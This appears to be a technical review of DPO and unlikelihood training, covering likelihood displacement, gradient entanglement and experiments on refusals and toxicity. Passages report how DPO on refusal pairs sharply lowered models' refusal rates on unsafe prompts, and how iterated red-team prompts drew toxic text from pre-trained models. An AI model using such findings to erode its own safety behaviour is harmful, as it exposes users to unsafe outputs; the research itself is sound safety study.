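$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'}\rangle.$$

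The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's next-token probabilities. Each is the inner product of two softmax gradients of the kind worked out earlier. If both responses have the same token at similar positions and the model gives it a probability well below 1, the coefficient is positive, and penalising the token in the rejected response also lowers its probability in the chosen one. If the tokens differ and are alternatives for the same position, the coefficient is typically negative, and the penalty raises the chosen token's probability.

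Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set them all to one. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score of a pair:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2.$$

A higher score means that the chosen and rejected responses are more similar and, according to the theory, that the chosen response will lose more probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training. In the paper's experiments, the score correctly ranked subsets of pairs by how far the probability of the chosen responses fell.

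The score depends heavily on response length. If every hidden vector were the same unit vector, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score $100 \times 150 - 100^2 = 5{,}000$, and swapping the lengths would give −7,500. Real hidden vectors differ, but over 99 per cent of the inner products that Razin and colleagues computed for Llama-3-8B on one common dataset were positive, so long rejected responses tend to raise the score. To filter data, they used a version that divides each sum by the number of tokens in it.

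Training on other pairs in the dataset can further lower the probability of a chosen response, most obviously when the same response is rejected for another prompt. Razin and colleagues show that this can happen even when the preferences in the other pairs are unrelated to that response.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues describe the problem without simplifying the network. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. For one small DPO step on one pair,

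$$\Delta \log p(y^+) \approx C\left(\|g_+\|^2 - \langle g_+, g_-\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log p(y^-) \approx C\left(\langle g_+, g_-\rangle - \|g_-\|^2\right),$$

where $C$ is the step size times $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The margin changes by $C\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss improves whatever happens to the two responses separately.

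| Inner product of the gradients | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than the chosen one's squared norm only | Falls | Falls further |
| Larger than the rejected one's squared norm only | Rises further | Rises |

The inner product of the two gradients cannot exceed both of their squared norms. In the No and Never example, the gradients start at 0.1 for No, the chosen token, and −0.9 for Never, the rejected one. Their product is negative, so No gains probability and Never loses it. At $h = 1$ the gradients are −0.94 and −1.94, and their product is 1.83. This is more than the squared gradient for No (0.89) but less than the one for Never (3.78), so both tokens lose probability.

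Yuan and colleagues observed that the gradient for the rejected response is often larger than the gradient for the chosen one, which makes both probabilities more likely to fall together than to rise together. This may be partly because the reference model has usually had supervised training on responses like the chosen ones, which makes their gradients smaller. The case where both probabilities rise matters for safety training, because a rejected response that the model should stop giving can become more likely while the loss improves.

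Strengthening the push on one response makes that response more likely to move in the intended direction and the other less likely to. If the push on the chosen response is $r$ times as strong, the chosen response's probability rises when the inner product is below $r\|g_+\|^2$, but the rejected response's probability falls only when the inner product is below $\|g_-\|^2/r$. Adding an NLL term on the chosen response increases $r$. Setting $r$ to $\|g_-\|/\|g_+\|$ satisfies both conditions for any pair, but it requires knowing the size of both gradients.

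The condition applies to any network, but only for steps small enough for the approximation to hold. One has to compute the gradients to find out which pairs violate it. CHES takes less compute and gives a prediction in advance, but it relies on the unconstrained features assumption.

### Pairs that differ in a few words

Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, saw chosen responses lose probability during DPO when the two responses in each pair were almost identical. Yuan and colleagues use the same assumptions to calculate how each token's probability changes when the two responses differ by one word. For example, the chosen response might be "She sold half as many clips in May" and the rejected one "She sold twice as many clips in May". As in the clips problem, the probability of the shared opening, "She sold", does not change, and the probability of "half" rises.

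The chosen response loses probability in the ending it shares with the rejected one. The analysis assumes that each word in this ending is more likely after the chosen word than after the rejected one. Suppose "as" has probability 0.9 after "half" and 0.8 after "twice", with one other token taking the rest in each case. The NLL part of the step raises the logit of "as" by $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, and the penalty lowers it by $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. If both updates act on the same logits, the logit of "as" falls by 0.1 overall and that of the other token rises by the same amount. The log-probability of "as" after "half" then drops by about 0.02 times the step size. If "half" and "twice" both start at 0.5, the log-probability of "half" rises by about 1 times the step size, so fifty such later words would cancel the gain and a longer ending would produce a net loss.

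This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the network treats the contexts after "half" and "twice" as the same, so the penalty in one has its full effect in the other. With separate logits, the chosen response would lose no probability. The second is that the chosen word makes the ending more likely. If the ending were likelier after "twice", the signs would reverse and the chosen response would gain probability at the ending as well. Razin and colleagues also found that on ordinary preference data, the number of edits between two responses did not predict which pairs caused displacement. Near-identical wording can therefore produce overlapping gradients, but it is a poor general test for them.

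### Why the DPO loss allows it

The DPO loss approaches its minimum, zero, as the margin grows without limit. For any fixed positive probability of the chosen response, the margin grows without limit as the rejected response's probability goes to zero.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a model with a separate parameter for every response and a dataset in which no response appears in two pairs. The model minimises the DPO loss if and only if the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and the probability of every chosen response stays above zero. A model can meet this condition while putting nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the training data.

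Fisch and colleagues show that $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, even though it sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model in the reinforcement-learning problem behind DPO. Most pairs are judged only once, so the chosen response wins every time in the data, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to an infinite difference in reward. No finite penalty can offset that difference, so $\beta$ affects only how quickly training approaches the degenerate solution.

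Repeated judgements would make the best margin finite. If three of four judges prefer the same response, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.75$, a margin of 11 with $\beta$ at 0.1. But the loss would still not determine the two probabilities themselves. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that any minimiser of the DPO loss remains a minimiser if the probabilities of all responses in the data are scaled down by a common factor and the freed probability is distributed over other responses in any way.

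Training does not necessarily reach these bad minima. Kim and colleagues also show that if each response changes only through the pairs that contain it, DPO makes a response more probable whenever it wins more often in the data than the model implies. A response that always wins would then gain probability at every step. They attribute displacement partly to correlations between responses with similar meanings, which this calculation leaves out. That agrees with the other analyses, in which the chosen response loses probability only because responses share parameters.

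A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and draws every word from the same distribution, is an extreme case of such sharing. Fisch and colleagues prove that DPO on one pair in this model steadily lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability and shifts probability towards text made only of the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. For example, if the vocabulary is "half", "twice" and "48", all equally likely at first, and the chosen response is "half 48" and the rejected one "twice 48", DPO raises the logit of "half", lowers that of "twice" by the same amount and leaves that of "48" unchanged. The probability of "half 48" starts at 0.11. When the logit of "half" has risen by 3, the probability of "half 48" has fallen to 0.04 and that of "half half" has risen to 0.90.

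The proposition is limited because an upper bound can fall without the probability itself falling. In this example, the probability of "half 48" first rises to 0.16. A transformer can also use a different distribution at each position, so it can give "half" a higher probability at one position without repeating it at others.

### When a decline is expected

Some researchers regard a fall in the chosen response as normal. *From r to Q* (2024), a later paper by Rafailov and others, bases this on an identity. Average the log-ratio between the trained model $p$ and the reference model over responses sampled from the reference model:

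$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p\right).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence on the right is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. So once training has changed the model's distribution, the average log probability of responses sampled from the reference model must have fallen. The reference model is usually trained on the chosen responses first. According to this argument, if it has learned to write responses like those, the chosen responses must lose probability.

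The first half of this is a theorem, but the second depends on how closely the reference model matches the chosen responses. If it perfectly matched a single chosen response per prompt, that response would start with probability one, which could only fall. Real reference models are far from a perfect match and still give the rejected responses some probability, so the rejected responses can account for the whole decline in the average log-ratio. For example, if training raised No from 0.6 to 0.90 in the three-token model and lowered the other two tokens from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.05 each, the average log-ratio would be −0.36. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in models that had no supervised training beforehand, so supervised training cannot be the only cause.

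Even an expected decline can be harmful. *From r to Q* itself warns that lowering the likelihood of all the training data in favour of "extrapolated responses" could cause over-fitting. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. In the clips problem, displacement is benign if "The answer is 72" loses probability to "She sold 72 clips", and catastrophic if it loses probability to "The answer is 96". They note that almost any displacement in mathematics is catastrophic, because so few responses are correct.

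The size of the fall in a chosen response's probability is a poor guide to what kind of fall it is. If each of 200 tokens in the response drops from a probability of 0.80 to 0.78, the whole response becomes about 160 times less likely. This could happen simply because the model now spreads its probability over more ways of wording the same answer.

### Where the probability goes in long responses

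Theorem 2 uses the token vectors to predict which single tokens gain probability. Razin and colleagues have a version for whole responses, in which the rate of change of a response's probability is calculated from how its hidden vectors align with those of the chosen and rejected responses. The formula has to be applied to one candidate response at a time, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{940}$ possible responses of 200 tokens, too many to check. It also doesn't show whether the responses that gain probability are good paraphrases, wrong answers or nonsense. Razin and colleagues leave this question open except in settings where responses are easy to classify.

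CHES does not predict what happens to any third response, since it only ranks pairs by how far the chosen response is likely to fall. The theory's rates of change also hold only for the model at one moment in training. In the three-token example, the rates calculated at the start correctly show the probability of No rising, and those calculated later correctly show it falling, but you have to follow the training to find that Yes ends up at 0.985. For a real model, that means sampling responses before and after training and reading or grading them.

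## Measurements of response probabilities during training

Researchers track a response during training by computing the log-probability of the same text under the current model at regular intervals, without having the model generate anything. They can do this with any text, including responses that appear in no preference pair, so they can also detect some of the probability that training moves to responses outside the pairs.

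### Chosen-only training

In a pilot study for *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne trained the language model OPT-350M on the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an AI assistant in which people picked the better of two responses. Training made the rejected responses more likely along with the chosen ones. The two remained about equally likely, and some rejected responses had higher log-probabilities than the chosen ones.

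Two replies to one prompt usually share a topic, a format and many words, so training a model to imitate one can also make the other more likely. Suppose the two solutions to the clips problem have 50 tokens in common and differ only in "half" and "twice". If training raises the probability of each shared token from 0.5 to 0.6, the log-probability of each solution rises by 9.1. If it also raises "half" from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers "twice" from 0.5 to 0.2, the log-probability of the chosen solution rises by 9.6 and that of the rejected one by 8.2. The model has then learned the right step, but the wrong solution has also become over 3,000 times as likely as before.

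A rise in the probability of rejected responses doesn't prove that imitation failed to teach the preference. In the pilot study, however, the gap between the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses stayed small, which Hong, Lee and Thorne attribute to the NLL loss not penalising rejected responses. The choice of model may also have contributed. OPT-350M is small and had no earlier fine-tuning on dialogue, so much of what it learned was probably the format that both responses share.

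Ren and Sutherland tracked many more kinds of text. They trained six Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated the responses. Every 25 updates, they measured the probabilities of 14 types of response to 500 of the training prompts. These included the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, chosen responses to other prompts, unrelated English sentences, random words, and the chosen response with its words shuffled.

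During chosen-only training, the average log-probability of the chosen responses rose from about −130 to −90. The log-probabilities of rejected responses, rephrasings and unrelated sentences rose slightly at first and then fell, while those of random and shuffled words fell from the start. Ren and Sutherland explain this by two opposing effects. Training on one response also raises the probability of similar text, while the softmax takes probability away from everything else. As the chosen response becomes likely, its gradient shrinks, and the loss of probability starts to outweigh the gain from similarity. Random words are too unlike the chosen response to get the initial gain.

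The probabilities of the rejected responses rose with those of the chosen ones in the pilot but eventually fell in Ren and Sutherland's runs. A likely reason is that Ren and Sutherland trained on the same 5,000 examples for several epochs (complete passes through the data), which gives a model time to learn the exact wording of each chosen response and lower the probability of the alternatives.

The probability of chosen responses to other training prompts kept rising throughout, although those responses did not answer the question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that supervised training can increase some hallucinations in this way, because the model learns phrases from the answer to one question and reuses them for another. They inferred this hypothesis about one type of hallucination from probabilities rather than from counts of false statements.

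### DPO on a single prompt

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues tested DPO in about the simplest case possible, with one prompt and one-token responses. Each prompt came from the Persona dataset and contained a statement and a question about whether the model would say it. They gave each model one epoch of supervised training on suitable one-word answers, then ran 100 DPO steps on one randomly chosen prompt, with $\beta$ at 0.1. They repeated this for ten prompts per pair of tokens. To rule out unstable training as an explanation for the results, they kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, which left at least five for each pair.

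| Model | Preference | Largest fall in the chosen token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other spellings of no; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of no; yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |
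| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of sure; Maybe, No, Never |

The average falls in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. The largest, for Llama-3-8B, is harmless because the probability moved from "Yes" to "yes" and to versions with a space in front, which count as separate tokens. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability mainly when the chosen and rejected tokens were similar, such as "No" and "Never".

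Each fall in the table is measured from a high point to a later low point within a run. Step-by-step records in the paper's appendix show milder effects. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No over Never, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after 5 steps. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers, and "no" with a space in front had risen by 0.90. In four of the six cases, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than at the start, including "Sure" in Llama-3-8B, which had risen by 0.86. Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the start of training with the end, so these four cases would not meet their definition, although the chosen token did lose probability during training.

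The experiments rule out some explanations. Displacement can occur without long responses or a large dataset, since each run used one prompt and two tokens. It also occurred without earlier supervised training, where the largest falls in probability ranged from 0.10 to 0.99. With IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.87. Squeezing cannot explain the Llama-3-8B result for Yes over No. "Yes" was already the most likely token, at 0.99, and squeezing moves probability towards the most likely output, so it would have kept "Yes" there.

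### DPO on ordinary preference pairs

After a stage of supervised training, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on the same 5,000 pairs they used for chosen-only training. Nearly all the responses they tracked became less likely.

| Response | Chosen-only training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Rises throughout | Falls, but more slowly than its rephrasings |
| Rejected | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls faster than its rephrasings |
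| Rephrasings of the chosen response | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall more slowly than those of the rejected one |
| Random or shuffled words | Fall throughout | Fall much faster |

The margin between chosen and rejected responses kept growing during these declines, and the order of the declines is what one would expect from the loss. DPO pushes up the probability of the chosen response directly and that of its rephrasings only through their similarity to it, so the chosen response falls least. But the penalty applies only to rejected responses, and similarity to those cannot explain why the probability of random words fell so quickly. In one run, Ren and Sutherland trained on chosen responses for ten epochs and then switched to DPO with a similar learning rate. Most of the log-probabilities began to fall much faster at the switch.

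They also found that the probability of the chosen responses fell further when the supervised stage before DPO was longer. This agrees with the argument in *From r to Q* that this probability has further to fall in a model that has already learned the chosen responses. Measurements from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless their supervised stages match.

Razin and colleagues found that whether chosen responses gain or lose probability depends on the training pairs. They selected subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score, a similarity measure they derived from the model's hidden vectors. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each subset for one epoch. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. When the subsets were instead selected by the number of edits between the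 two responses or by the similarity of their last hidden vectors, chosen responses became more likely in almost all of them.

This appears to conflict with the general decline in Ren and Sutherland's runs, but they trained for much longer. With 32 pairs per update, 512 pairs allow only 16 updates, whereas Ren and Sutherland trained for up to eight epochs on ten times as many pairs. Chosen responses may gain probability during the first few updates and lose it later, as in the single-prompt tests, although neither study measured this on matched data.

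### Where the lost probability went

The responses that Ren and Sutherland tracked were all losing probability, so some other text had to be gaining it. To find it, they took the model's most likely next token after each prefix of the chosen response. Over eight epochs of DPO, the summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63, a larger gain than the chosen responses made in chosen-only training.

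The resulting sequence is not something the model would write. As Ren points out, each token follows a prefix of the chosen response instead of the model's own previous choices, so the tokens need not form a sentence. Ren and Sutherland also pick the top tokens again at every measurement, so these tokens can change during training. The increase therefore shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but doesn't prove that the initially most likely tokens gained the probability. For a sequence of 100 tokens, a rise from −113 to −63 would take the typical probability of the top token from 0.32 to 0.53.

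Ren also measured the probability of the top tokens after prefixes made of random words. It rose during DPO too, so the predictions became more concentrated even in contexts far from the training data. The trends were similar in models from 410 million to about 3 billion parameters.

Concentrated predictions can make a model repeat itself, because a likely phrase tends to lead back to itself. Ren gives examples of this repetition from models after DPO, including one that thanks the user again and again. Ren did not count how often this happened, so the examples show only that it can happen.

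Ren ran a small simulation to test whether pairing each penalty with an update that raises a chosen response prevents the concentration. The model had a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicted each token from the previous one, with fixed hidden vectors and random sequences as data. Updates that only raised chosen tokens made the predictions flatter, but adding penalties of equal strength made them noticeably more peaked. Ren concludes that the chosen and rejected updates do not cancel over a sequence. However, random data is a poor test of this because it contains no preference to learn. The paired updates push the logits up and down at random, which spreads them apart and would have produced some concentration even without squeezing.

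*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for why the penalty changes predictions so quickly. Updates against rejected responses widen the gap between the model's probabilities and their targets fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply. The paper treats squeezing and displacement as the same effect. The measurements suggest they are different, since "Yes" in Llama-3-8B lost nearly all its probability while it was the most likely output.

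### Training on the rejected response first

According to the squeezing calculation, a penalty does the most damage to the rest of the distribution when the rejected response is already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland tried to avoid this by first making the rejected response likely. They ran supervised training on both responses in each pair, then ordinary DPO. Although the first stage teaches the model to write responses that the second stage penalises, they reasoned that most rejected responses are decent answers. Imitating them should therefore raise the probability of a broad range of reasonable text, from which DPO can then remove the worse part.

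The probabilities changed as Ren and Sutherland had predicted. The probabilities of other responses fell more slowly during DPO than they did when DPO followed the usual supervised stage. The most probable tokens lost probability when DPO began, then gained it more slowly than after the usual stage. These results are better evidence for squeezing than the earlier curves, because Ren and Sutherland changed the supposed cause, the low starting probability of the rejected response, and the effect shrank.

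To check whether the responses improved, ChatGPT and Claude 3 compared the outputs of models given two epochs of either kind of supervised training, followed by identical DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model whose supervised training used both responses.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
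| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO the model was slightly worse, as expected after imitating rejected responses, so the extra supervised data alone is unlikely to have produced its later lead. The size of that lead depended on the judge. After two epochs of DPO, the model was clearly ahead with ChatGPT as the judge and close to even with Claude 3. Both versions still produced some repetitive text. The comparison is between two ways of preparing for DPO, so it doesn't show whether either is better than chosen-only training.

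Ren warns that the method is risky if the rejected responses contain harmful material, because DPO may not fully undo what the supervised stage taught. Ren suggests training on a variety of acceptable alternative responses instead, or removing the sensitive parts of the rejected ones first.

### Refusals before and after DPO

Log-probabilities of particular texts don't measure how often a model behaves well. Razin and colleagues measured both in an experiment on safety training, where a judge model could classify every response as a refusal or a non-refusal. They started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe prompts, and used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model decided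 which was better.

The models refused so often that, for over 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. A trainer might have expected the pairs of refusals to be useless but harmless. Breaking ties between refusals at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals did not cause the drop.

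Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset. The result for two refusals resembles the No and Never example, in that penalising one refusal also made the other less likely and harmful responses more likely. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

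Razin and colleagues then tried three changes. The first added an NLL term on the chosen response to the DPO loss. The second replaced the pairs with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench, each with one refusal and one non-refusal written by various other models. The third kept only the 5 per cent of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores.

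| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| With an NLL term on the chosen response | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| On human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| On the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the NLL term |

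The runs differ in more than the change under test. Five per cent of the roughly 370 training pairs is about 18, less than one batch of 32. Such a short run could explain why refusals did not collapse, but not why they became more common. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more made refusals collapse again. The human-labelled run used one-fifth the learning rate of the others. Its chosen responses also came from other models, so they may have started out less likely and had more room to rise.

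The filtered run is the clearest evidence that chosen responses can become less likely without the model's outputs getting worse. In Gemma-2B-IT, the chosen responses lost almost as much log-probability with filtering as without it. For a 200-token response, the losses would be equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by about 0.80 with filtering and 0.74 without. Yet refusals became more common in the filtered run and much rarer in the unfiltered one. A chosen refusal is one of many possible refusals, and its log-probability doesn't show whether the probability it lost went to other refusals or to harmful responses.

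The NLL term raised the log-probability of the chosen responses more than filtering did, but it increased refusals less. A trainer who compared the two methods by chosen log-probability would therefore have picked the one with the lower refusal rate.

A model may behave better even when most of the tracked text becomes less probable. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, and infer that displacement is probably benign in many of those cases. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, researchers separated the chosen and rejected parts of the DPO loss and measured at successive checkpoints whether each moved the model towards a set of target outcomes. Early on, the chosen part moved it towards the targets and the rejected part moved it away. Later, the rejected part began to affect outcomes on data unlike the training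 data, but had no clear effect on familiar data. The researchers suggest that penalising rejected responses may help DPO generalise better than supervised training. The log-probabilities of the training pairs would not show this benefit.

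## Experiments with the plain penalty

Most direct trials of the unlikelihood and negated NLL losses date from 2019 to 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones, so their absolute scores are now only of historical interest. The comparisons within each experiment are still useful because they show what the penalty improves and what it makes worse relative to ordinary training.

### Repetition in Wikipedia text

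Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They gave it 50 words of an article and had it write the next 100. When the model always chose the most likely next word, about 43 per cent of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text. In one continuation, the model began to list the languages in a song and then repeated "Portuguese" over and over.

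They compared their basic token-level penalty on words that had already occurred in the article with a sequence-level penalty on phrases the model repeated in its own continuations. The sequence-level version took only 1,500 extra updates at the end of training, about half using the penalty and half using the earlier loss.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, most likely word | Repeated four-word sequences, beam search | Perplexity |
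|---|---|---|---|
| NLL only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text. It is the exponential of the average NLL per word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 25 corresponds to a typical probability of 1/25 for the correct word. The token-level penalty raised perplexity by 5 per cent. The sequence-level penalty cut repetition by more than two thirds without raising perplexity.

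The softmax calculation may explain why the sequence-level penalty did so little harm. During training, the model generated its continuations by always taking the most likely word, so every penalised word was the most likely one at its position. Penalising the most likely output raises the probability of all the others, so there is no squeezing. The token-level penalty also falls on words that would have been reasonable there.

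Crowdworkers compared pairs of continuations and picked the more natural one. They preferred the model with both penalties to the NLL-only model 82 per cent of the time, and the model with only the sequence-level penalty 71 per cent of the time. They preferred the model with only the token-level penalty 57 per cent of the time, which was not statistically significant. The advantage was also less clear when the NLL-only model used random sampling or a block on repeated phrases, which change how the model picks words but not the model itself. Crowdworkers then preferred the penalised model about 60 per cent of the time, again not significantly. Language researchers preferred it more clearly, 83 per cent of the time against random sampling and 74 per cent against the block on repeated phrases.

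### Contradictions in dialogue

Li and colleagues tested their penalty on contradictory replies with Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a dialogue model with NLL on the pairs without a contradiction and with unlikelihood on every token of the contradictions. They then gave the model a first sentence and two possible replies, one of them a contradiction, and counted the reply with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

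| Measure | Baseline | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a reply that follows over a contradiction | 72% | 96% |
| Chooses a neutral reply over a contradiction | 18% | 78% |
| Perplexity of replies that follow | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Perplexity of contradictions | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Perplexity of ordinary dialogue | 11.4 | 11.9 |

The baseline did worse than chance on neutral replies, probably because a contradiction often repeats most of the first sentence's words. Unlikelihood training reduced the typical probability of a token in a contradiction from 0.08 to 0.004, while making ordinary dialogue only slightly less predictable.

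The model also learned to use context rather than just avoid certain words. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said that they did not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when they had said that they did.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the baseline had no training on Dialogue NLI, while the other model received both the good pairs and the penalty. However, contradictions became much less likely in this test and replies without a contradiction did not become more likely, which points to the penalty as the cause of the improvement. In a second test with full conversations, the effect was smaller. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model chose neutral replies 70 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent. In both tests the model ranked ready-made sentences, so neither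 measures how often it contradicts itself when it writes.

Li and colleagues also varied the strength of a penalty on words that the model used more often than people do. The most frequent words made up 49 per cent of the baseline's output and 40 per cent of human replies. A penalty weight of 100 lowered the model's share to 43 per cent and raised perplexity from 11.4 to 12.5. A weight of 1,000 matched the human share but raised perplexity to 14.4 and reduced the overlap between the model's replies and the human ones. So even a penalty that fades can harm the model if its weight is high enough.

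### Penalising, filtering or labelling bad text

The cleanest comparison between penalising bad text and ignoring it comes from pre-training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch, each on 3.32 billion tokens of text. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code in the training data, and there were no preference pairs.

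They repeated the experiment for three kinds of bad text. The first was toxic language, which they scored with a classifier. The second was personal information, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, which they found with a detection program. The third was Python code that breaks PEP 8, the language's standard style guide.

Ordinary pre-training imitates all the text. Filtering discards the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same number of tokens. The unlikelihood method imitates the acceptable sentences and applies the token-level penalty to the others. Labelling, which Korbak and colleagues call conditional training, imitates everything but puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence. The model later generates text starting from the "good" marker. Korbak and colleagues also tried two methods that weight sentences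 by their scores, but both reduced bad text only slightly and made the models considerably less capable.

Filtering corresponds to chosen-only training, and unlikelihood training corresponds to training with a penalty on the rejected responses. The match is not exact, because filtering removes whole documents, including their good sentences, while the penalty applies to single sentences. The unlikelihood model was therefore trained on more varied text than the filtered one, which should have given it an advantage.

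#### How much bad text the models wrote

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same tools. Labelling lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and also gave the best scores on personal information. Filtering was best on code style and otherwise second best or close to it. Unlikelihood reduced toxicity substantially but made little difference to personal information or code style.

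They then attacked the models with prompts that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote to draw out bad text. Over ten rounds, the most successful prompts from each round served as examples for the next. On toxicity, the unlikelihood model was the most robust. The best prompt found against each model produced replies with an average toxicity score of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for labelling and 0.008 for unlikelihood. On personal information, unlikelihood was the least robust method and the only one not significantly better than ordinary pre-training.

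The type of bad text may explain this difference. An insult usually depends on a few words, so a model that avoids those words will write few insults. A phone number, by contrast, can contain any digits. If a digit has a probability of 0.1, the unlikelihood factor is only 0.11, so the penalty lowers that probability only weakly. Most of the probability the digit loses goes to other digits, which work equally well in a phone number.

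#### What the penalty cost

The unlikelihood model for toxicity avoided toxic text, but it had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Labelling gave slightly higher accuracy than ordinary pre-training. Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. GLUE involves no text generation, so it tests how much useful knowledge of language the model gained from pre-training.

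| Pre-training | GLUE average, toxicity models | Sentiment task only, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 89.0 | 72.1 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 87.2 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 81.9 | 72.9 |
| Labelling | 71.4 | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| None | 53.4 | 79.9 | – |

The toxicity penalty hurt performance most on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where the unlikelihood model scored only two points more than a model with no pre-training. Models trained with toxic text filtered out lost less than two points, so the damage came mainly from penalising toxic text rather than from leaving it out.

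The definition of bad text may have made this worse. The reported threshold for toxicity is 0.00078. If this is a probability, as the scoring method suggests, a sentence that the classifier rated 99.9 per cent likely to be harmless still received the full penalty. Filtering used the same threshold on document averages, and labelling used an even lower one. Misclassifying harmless sentences did little damage there, because filtering only removes them and labelling still trains on them, whereas unlikelihood trains the model not to write them. Preference data has a similar problem, since many rejected responses are good.

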